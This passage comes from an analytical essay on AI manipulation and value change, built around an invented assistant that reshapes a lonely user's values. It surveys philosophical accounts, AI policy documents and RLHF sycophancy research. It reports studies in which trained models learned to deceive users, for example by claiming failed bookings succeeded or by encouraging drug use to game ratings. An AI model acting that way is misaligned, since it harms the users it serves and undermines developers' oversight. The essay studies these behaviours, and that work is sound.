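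However, Pettigrew's version of this objection does not apply to someone whose weights already favour the nudge. If Nora gives her present and later selves equal weight and would otherwise have stayed at home, his objection to the company's power does not cover her. He could extend it to cover her, but then the company's power would rule out Comfort whatever her average was.

I think it is a mistake to use the same test for a person's own choices and for what others may do to her. When Nora chooses for herself, she may well decide that her future contentment outweighs her present distaste. But a helper should change her only if the weighted average favours the change and Nora agrees to it by the values she had before the helper began to influence her. Unhappy Parent would agree to adopt, but his average is against it, while Happy Parent would not agree even though his average favours adoption.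 Comfort fails because Nora would refuse it, and no later attachment, however strong, could make up for that.

This requirement suits adults better than children, who often have no settled values to consult, and it may be too strict even for some adults. Anton, the widower who thinks he would betray his wife if he stopped grieving, does not want to go to a bereavement group, so under this requirement nobody could steer him towards one. That seems right if a friend would have to trick him into going, but wrong if the friend would only have to explain why he should.

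## What separates teaching and honest persuasion from manipulation?

A friend who explains to Anton why a bereavement group might help is trying to change his mind, and so is a friend who tricks him into going. A ban on changing people's minds would stop both, along with every teacher and therapist. Some researchers have proposed something close to such a ban for AI, by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reply that a system that chooses maths exercises must aim to change what students believe in order to be useful.

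Anyone who wants to disregard manipulated approval therefore has to explain which influences are manipulative. Three accounts give different answers about the following invented helpers:

- A tutor has a pupil who is sure he can't do maths. She starts him on problems she knows he can solve, and doesn't tell him why.
- A flatterer tells a novelist that her dull manuscript is brilliant, because he wants to meet her agent.
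- A therapist treats a man's fear of dogs, with his agreement, by rewarding him each time he goes nearer to one.
- An assistant tells Nora that its company is as good for her as friends would be, and it is sincere, supposing that an AI system can be.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who persuades you gives you reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to you. Someone who coerces you leaves you only one acceptable option, but you still understand what you are doing and why. Someone who manipulates you interferes with your decision without your noticing, so you serve their purposes while thinking the decision is your own.

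They imagine a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, his friends openly parade martinis in front of him. He may give in, but he can see what they are doing, so they have not manipulated him. In another version, his friends know that he worries about his weight, and they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He decides not to drink, which he agrees is the better decision, but they have manipulated him into it. On this account, manipulation can do a person good.

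Nobody is aware of everything that affects her decisions, so Susser and colleagues need to explain how much may go unnoticed. They answer that people can rely on certain assumptions about what influences them, and a hidden influence makes those assumptions false. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess who put it there and why. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put it there, his guess would be wrong, and he could rightly feel manipulated. Nora similarly assumes that her assistant discusses the choir to help her decide whether to go. If the company has tuned it to prolong conversations, she is wrong about what is influencing her, even though she knows it is a commercial product.

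The tutor is an awkward case, because her method might fail if the boy knew she had picked easy problems. Susser and colleagues could answer that pupils expect teachers to arrange exercises for their benefit. This seems right, but it means a helper may hide her method as long as her purpose is what people expect.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is not hidden. In one example, Zaire is an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why, but starts to have doubts anyway. Susser and colleagues would have to say either that she could not resist, in which case the advertisers coerced her, or that she could resist and simply acted on bad reasons, and neither description fits her case well.

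Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, which suggests that victims should have been more alert. This objection is less convincing, because Susser and colleagues also condemn manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can be manipulative in this sense even if one alert customer notices it.

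The problem with the account in Nora's case is that disclosure would be enough to rule out manipulation. If the company told her that it had built the assistant to keep her talking, the influence would no longer be hidden, but comfort might still change her values in the same way.

### Influence meant to lead someone astray

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from ideals for our states of mind. Our beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Our desires should match what we believe we have most reason to do, and our emotions should suit the situation. On his account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone fall further short of these ideals.

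These ideals are the influencer's own. Noggle compares manipulation to lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not lying. Similarly, someone who tries to make you angry does not manipulate you if he thinks you ought to be angry.

This account deals well with the therapist and with the tutor, who thinks the boy's low opinion of himself is false. Noggle counts it as therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes he has reason to do. Students who conditioned their professor to lecture from the hallway would be manipulating him, because he had no reason to want to stand there. The flatterer also manipulates the novelist, even if she knows he flatters everyone.

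But the assistant does not manipulate Nora, because it believes what it tells her. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser does not manipulate people either, though he allows that we may criticise the advertiser on other grounds. A company could then avoid the charge of manipulation by building an assistant that believed the company's advertising.

Some philosophers decide whether influence is manipulative by what is actually faulty, rather than by what the influencer thinks is faulty. On this view, the assistant manipulates Nora if its company is not in fact as good for her as that of friends. But then we must know what is good for Nora before we can tell whether her approval was manipulated, and a judgement-based theorist wants to use her approval to find out what is good for her.

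Noggle's account has a further problem when combined with a simple judgement-based theory. Suppose the assistant thinks that its company is doing Nora no good at present, but tries to convince her otherwise. If it succeeds, the theory implies that her belief will be true. An assistant that accepted the theory would therefore not be trying to give her a false belief. It would still be manipulating her if it lied about the choir or distracted her from relevant facts, but it might convince her without doing either.

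### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants you to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons you may have for doing so. He would have used it even if it revealed none. For example, a meditation app's reminders may show users why mindfulness is worthwhile. They are still manipulative if the designers would have sent them even if they didn't, to increase use of the app.

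On this account, the assistant is manipulating Nora if it would have praised itself whether or not this gave her any insight into her situation, even if it believes every word of the praise. A company that kept the praise because it made customers stay would be manipulating her too.

By this standard, the tutor is not manipulative if she chose the easy problems because solving them would show the boy what he can do. The same lesson would be manipulative if she only wanted his parents to keep paying. The therapist does count as manipulative, since she uses rewards because they work, and a reward for approaching a dog does not reveal any reason to be less afraid of dogs. Klenk accepts similar results about parents of young children and officials who use nudges, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong and suspects that it is often permissible.

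| | Is the influence hidden? | Does the helper mean to lead the person astray? | Is the helper indifferent to revealing reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Her method is, but not her purpose | No | No, if she wants to show the boy what he can do |
| Flatterer | Yes, unless the novelist sees through him | Yes | Yes |
| Therapist | No | No | Yes, but she may be justified |
| Sincere assistant | Only if someone conceals a purpose | No | Yes, if it would have praised itself anyway |

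Klenk's account is the most useful one for Nora's case because it focuses on why the helper chose its method. But we can't use it alone to decide whose approval to disregard. The man who has lost his fear of dogs has good reason to be glad, even though Klenk would call his treatment manipulative.

A single definition may not cover every kind of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative, although they need not involve secrecy or trickery. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to include them by arguing that pressure leads people into the mistake of acting against their own better judgement, so all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Shlomo Cohen argues in another 2025 book that manipulation has no sharp boundary. On his view, influences are more or less manipulative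 depending on how many features of the clearest cases they have, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency.

If Cohen is right, a judgement-based theorist can't simply discard manipulated approval and keep the rest. She could instead give approval less weight the more manipulative its origins were. This is plausible, but a helper that manipulated people only slightly would then get nearly full credit for the approval it obtained.

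### Can an AI system intend to manipulate?

Noggle's and Klenk's accounts both depend on what the influencer thinks or cares about, which is hard to discover even about a person. Carroll and colleagues consider what we would need to know about an AI system. They discuss four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but do not offer a definition themselves.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It may still not manipulate anyone, because it may never learn how. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative human writing in its training data.

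Intent is meant to separate systematic influence from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible for its safety.

One proposal they discuss, by Hal Ashton, draws on criminal law to define intent. Under it, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. To apply this to Nora's assistant, we would have to know what it predicts and what counts as a benefit for it. But researchers cannot simply read a language model's predictions and aims from its internal workings, and if we asked the assistant, its answers would just be more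 of the behaviour we were trying to explain.

Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose the assistant praises itself to lonely users, who then stay longer. With users who dislike boasting, it stops praising itself and asks about their families instead, which also makes them stay. This would be good evidence that it aims to keep people talking, but it would not show that the assistant thinks it is misleading them. It would therefore support a charge of careless influence better than the kind of charge Noggle has in mind.

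Leaving intent out of the definition, however, seems to make it too strict. It could count as manipulation something covert, harmful and rewarding that a system did only once, while still trying out behaviours at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a compromise, which is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulative influence. This is attractive in practice because investigators can ask to see a company's records of what it measured and rewarded.

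The remaining features are covertness and harm. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because if a person knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it, the system has persuaded her. But it is hard to establish what users know. They may misunderstand how a system works, and even its designers may not understand its strategies. Asking users whether the system changed them may also encourage them to say yes.

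To find out whether an influence did harm, we need something to compare the result with. If we compare a person with how she was before, every change looks harmful, including what she learned from the news. We could instead estimate how she would have changed without the system, but people change for the worse on their own too, and it is unclear what "without the system" means if she would have used a competitor's system instead. Nora's case is harder still because her original standard and the one Comfort gives her lead to opposite answers.

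Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. They admit that companies have a conflict of interest here, and that it may be wrong to respect some of the wishes people express. Asking Nora what she wants would help if the company asked early enough, but asking later whether she approves would not, since Comfort secures that approval.

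### Changes a person can steer

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change happens, not by whether the new values are good. Christman's test of autonomy also looks at how a change happens, but Ammann emphasises how far the person directs it herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it.

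Ammann's examples are all about coming to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system starts supplying videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between, because nobody forced it, but Finley did not seek it and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

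This explains why the same result could be acceptable in one case and objectionable in another. If Nora suspected she would be happier alone and asked the assistant to help her find out, she would resemble Daniel. If the assistant refused on the grounds that it must never alter a user's values, it might prevent a legitimate change. In Comfort, however, the assistant starts the change and Nora does not know where it is heading, so she is more like Finley.

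Being able to stop is a limited safeguard. Nora can go back to the choir at any time, but the further Comfort has gone, the less she wants to. Her freedom to reverse the change is most valuable at the start, when she is least aware that there is anything to reverse. Reversibility also can't be necessary in every case. Parents cannot undo having a child, but their new values may still be legitimate if they chose parenthood freely. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

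### What the current rules forbid

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user" and want helpfulness to reflect care for people's deeper interests. They treat reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it herself.

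This condition depends on a judgement that the assistant can shape, since Nora would endorse her reliance after several months of Comfort but not before. The model also has to estimate during the conversation whether she would endorse it, so a model that overestimates the value of its company would tend to err towards predicting that she would.

The constitution has other protections that depend less on Nora's approval. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and it treats an influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. That warning sign would not stop a sincere assistant, which might be comfortable telling Nora what it was doing. The passage on people who rely on Claude for emotional support is more useful for her. It says that Claude may give this support but should also care whether they have other good sources of it.

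OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. Nora's approval would not excuse this. But applying the rule means deciding whether a model has an agenda, which raises the same difficulty as deciding what it intends, and a sincere assistant might have no agenda except to help her.

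In October 2025 OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Comfort would violate this no matter how happy Nora was with it, and nobody would need to know what the assistant intended to identify the violation. The drawback is that OpenAI has to assume that contact with other people is good for users. This is true of most people but may not be true of Ira, who was relieved to let his friendships lapse.

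Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation.

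The Act's introductory recitals add that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. They also state that the ban does not affect lawful psychological treatment, and that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. The ban therefore does not cover the therapist, and it may not cover the sincere assistant either. If Comfort tells Nora only true things after earning her trust, its lawyers could argue that it did not impair her ability to decide, and that losing interest in making friends is not a significant harm.

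A regulator or a court would settle those questions, so Nora's approval would not decide them. Her approval could still affect the outcome, because much of the evidence about how the assistant had affected her would have to come from her, and she would say she was glad of the effect. She would also be unlikely to complain, but the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to the authorities, so her sister could.

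## What does an AI system learn to do when it is rewarded for approval?

An assistant could come to treat Nora as Comfort does without its developers planning it. Developers train many chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. If lonely users gave better ratings to an assistant that praised its own companionship than to one that kept mentioning the choir, training would make the praise more common. Whether this happens depends on what people reward and on whether the system can change what they will reward later.

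### Training on ratings

A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and each update makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals can cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. If flattering replies score well, the model will flatter more often, whether or not it has a concept of approval.

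Training involves far more replies than people could rate, so developers usually build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts people's ratings. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits their choices. In the most widely used version,

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly, but it is penalised for departing too far from how it wrote before.

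### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this process can make a model more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They focus on agreement with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

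Suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief half the time, and agreeing replies score 1 point more than corrections. After training, it will agree 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 88 per cent with β = 2. A model that originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach about 3 and 7 per cent. Training therefore adds less false agreement when the model rarely agreed to begin with.

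The extra point comes from the raters, who may like supportive replies or may hold the false belief themselves. But training can reduce sycophancy even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine corrections in ten are slightly annoying, and 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement to them. The tenth is so clear that 99 per cent of raters prefer it to agreement. To fit these choices, the reward model must score agreement 0.4 points above the ordinary corrections and 4.6 points below the clear one. The average correction then scores about 0.1 points more than agreement, so gentle training would make the model less sycophantic.

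Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, but less sycophantic on the rest. Selecting for approval therefore favoured the truth on most of these questions. But questions about how to live, unlike these, often have no correct answer that many raters would know.

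Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because she will be judging replies to her own belief. They have not tested this, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is rating a reply to her own prompt.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

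According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because it withdrew all the changes at once, the rollback does not show how much the ratings contributed.

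Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new signal had rewarded.

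OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. Giving it more weight should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but could encourage the behaviour of an assistant like Nora's, whose users stay satisfied because it has changed what satisfies them.

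### When the system can change the judge

A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), defines reward hacking as training that produces replies with high predicted reward but not correspondingly high true utility. An example is long-winded replies that score highly on the reward model but bore people. The definition works well as long as people's values stay the same. Comfort may not count as reward hacking, because by the end Nora does value what she is getting.

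Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a model for such cases. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a single reward function scores every step. They replace this function with a whole family of them, one for each standard the person might have, and allow the system's actions to affect which standard she has. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

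- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible standards, each written θ;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*, the probability of each next state and next standard, given the present ones and the system's action;
- *R*(θ), the scores that a person with standard θ would give to each possible step.

θ is called a "cognitive state" because, besides values, it includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens.

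A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to have. If one policy is best by all of them, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the designers have to decide which standards count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. His scores for each step are as follows:

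| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original standard | 10 | −100 |
| By his standard as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by Bob's original standard is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has come to like them, while the best policy by his new standard is always to show them.

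Suppose developers train the system to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, and Bob scores each step by the standard he has at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original standard, but every later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, showing a conspiracy theory at every step gives a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200, whereas doing nothing gives 10*H*.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
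|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step onwards, influencing Bob brings more reward. The same can happen when the alternative is real help. Suppose an assistant's reward is Nora's monthly rating of her life, and that both kinds of help take effect immediately. With Friends, she rates her life 7 every month. With Comfort, she rates it 2 in the first month, when she still judges by her original standard, and 9 every month after that. Friends has the higher total after three months, 21 to 20, but Comfort has the higher total after four, 29 to 28.

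A defender of this objective might argue that Bob would have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist much lower than −100 if it were really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that the new Bob could then raise his own scores so that influencing him still produced the higher total, and the two Bobs would keep changing their scores to outweigh each other's. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other.

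They give another example in which that assumption leads the system to do something that no standard favours. A person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points either way, but the system earns more by influencing her because she then scores everything higher. Her values may not have changed at all. An assistant that taught Elena, the injured cellist, to use higher numbers for the same life would be rewarded in the same way.

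### Looking further ahead

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective changes how the person's standard develops, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues prove that looking far enough ahead creates such an incentive under certain conditions. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part.
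- The person has one of two standards. She starts with θ₀, and the system can change it to θ₁ by taking a particular action in a state it is able to reach.
- Once she has θ₁, she never goes back.
- The system maximises the sum of her scores, each given by her standard at the time.

Let *r̄* be the average score per step in the long run. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

*r̄*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

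for some positive number ε, then there is an influence incentive whenever *H* is large enough. Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*₁ is the state just after the change, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes her standard. In words, if the person would in the long run give higher average scores with the new standard than she ever could with the old one, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by changing her.

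The proof works because the loss from changing someone is fixed while the gain keeps growing, as it does with Comfort. Bob recovers when the system stops, so his case does not meet the proof's assumptions, but the table gives the same result.

Making a system look less far ahead does not reliably fix the problem. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait later loses the reader's trust. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a video site always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and regularly retrains its predictions on the results. It considers only one choice at a time, but under ideal conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

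### Eight possible objectives

If the choice of horizon can't solve the problem, a better objective might. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in the standard used to score each step.

| Objective | What scores each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The standard she has at that step | It rewards changing her standard to one that gives higher scores. |
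| Final reward | The standard she ends up with | It ignores all her earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step. |
| Initial reward | The standard she starts with | It can keep her from changing her mind, or make her miserable for the sake of a goal she no longer has. |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards she would have had without the system | It gives no credit for improving on those standards, and can still reward harmful influence. |
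| Constrained real-time reward | Her standard at that step, but the system may not alter how her standards develop | It rules out good influence as well as bad, and may leave the system little to do. |
| Myopic reward | Her present standard, looking only one step ahead | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable. |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it. |
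| Unambiguous desirability | Every standard she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | It may permit only inaction. |

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to win clicks over time come closest to the first objective. Ordinary training on ratings is closer to the second, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Both comparisons simplify how developers train real systems. Pettigrew's weighted average of present and later ratings would be another option, but a strong enough later attachment could outweigh any present objection.

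Relying on the initial standard can leave a person unhappy, although it may seem the safest choice for Nora because it favours Friends. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. A system that maximises the scores he would originally have given will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

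No formula that uses only the scores can be right in every case. To show this, Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. A digital personal trainer can leave her alone, which she scores 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores −100. Once she has exercised, she scores the nudges 100. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's later, energetic ones. The two problems are mathematically identical, so any formula that gives the answer these people want in one will give the wrong answer in the other.

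### A veto for every standard

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. If *EU*(θ, π) is the total score that standard θ is expected to give policy π, the system may follow π only if

*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, inaction) for every θ the person could come to have.

The assistant must choose a passing policy that no other passing policy beats by one standard without doing worse by another. This rule permits some persuasion. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor thinks staying undecided would be the worst outcome, and would still think so after becoming either one, so the assistant may persuade Taylor to take up either career.

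If Nora has only two possible standards, the rule permits Friends and rules out Comfort, just as asking her both before and after would.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Each conspiracy theory lowers the score by 110 points on his original standard compared with doing nothing, so even one is too many. Diana's trainer has to leave her on the sofa for the same reason. Inaction always passes because it can't be worse than itself, but there is no guarantee that any useful policy will.

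The more persuasive a system is, the worse this problem becomes, because the rule counts every standard the system could give the person, whether or not it ever would. If Nora's assistant could convince her that choirs are cults, it could no longer help her join one, because she would object to that help under the new standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good options, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. Designers could instead ignore standards that only manipulation would produce, but they would then have to define manipulation.

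### Training on simulated users

These examples prove that an objective can reward influence, but not that training would find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested something close to this on large language models, or LLMs. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users. The researchers wrote scenarios of four kinds, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts:

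- Users tell a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence.
- Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool always fails and they can't see the error.
- Users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their opinions.

The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with it, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

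Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk people out of their trips. In the third scenario, the model learned to leave out the risks, because simulated users who took up the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

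At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else good advice. The descriptions in the main experiment hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without the hints. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

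Williams and colleagues also looked at the reasoning the model wrote before replying, which usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Their online summary, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describes a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The model recommended it anyway, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if it does, an assistant trained in this way could sincerely believe it is helping while giving harmful advice, so checking its sincerity would not protect users.

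The experiments show that an AI model can learn to exploit approval, but not that it will learn to spend months changing someone's standard, which the changing-reward model might suggest. Nearly all the simulated users already had the tastes or blind spots that the AI model exploited. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because it did not involve deep or lasting changes to what users valued. The third scenario comes closest to Comfort, since the AI model's advice led to an experience that improved later ratings, but the researchers admit that they built this reward in and that it is unrealistic. Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

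### Hearts from real users

Meta later trained its chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can add to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight for hearts. Then they randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

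| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more positive and bubbly. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. An affectionate farewell could earn hearts without improving the rest of the conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request.

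The results from real users are much milder than those from simulated ones, partly because the other two reward models pushed training in a different direction, and partly because Han and colleagues measured averages, which could hide harm to a small group. They did not test whether the chatbot changed what its users valued, but they found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Meta took this as a sign that hearts reflect satisfaction, but people also return to things they have become dependent on.

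### Changing the training

Meta's experiment is also evidence that developers can limit the problem. With the smaller weight on hearts, the chatbot lost less helpfulness and said goodbye less often than with the larger one. But it still said goodbye nearly three times as often as the baseline, and its safety score fell by about as much as with the larger weight.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted change, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, where agreement scores 1 point too much, that penalty is 1 point. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent the increase in sycophancy, this one changes the trained model least. They have not tried it in training, but they cite 2024 experiments in which Papadatos and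 Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The penalty depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, and training for a high score may teach the model forms of agreement that the detector misses.

Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues tried to repair their own models. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm, though it sometimes improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not in every scenario. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but became better at talking people out of them. The therapist model learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through, then gave advice so harmful that the filter would have rejected nearly all of it.

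These remedies work best when someone other than the user can tell that a reply is bad. A developer can check whether a user's belief is false or whether a booking went through. To penalise Comfort, the company would have to decide for itself that time with the assistant is worse for Nora than time with friends, or rely on the ratings she would have given before the assistant began to persuade her. If it always relied on those earlier ratings, it would also have to keep Derek writing poetry.

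## Do people approve of AI help that does them no good?

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would like, so their experiments cannot show how easily real people are pleased. Since 2025 several teams have run experiments with people or studied how users rate real conversations. The results bear on three claims: that users approve of poor help, that the help changes the standard they rate it by, and that it leaves them no better off. By Nora's original standard, Comfort would make all three true of her, but any of them can be true without the others. Someone who has always enjoyed agreement will rate a flatterer highly without changing her standard, so high ratings for poor help do not show that it works as Comfort does.

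### Taking sides in a quarrel

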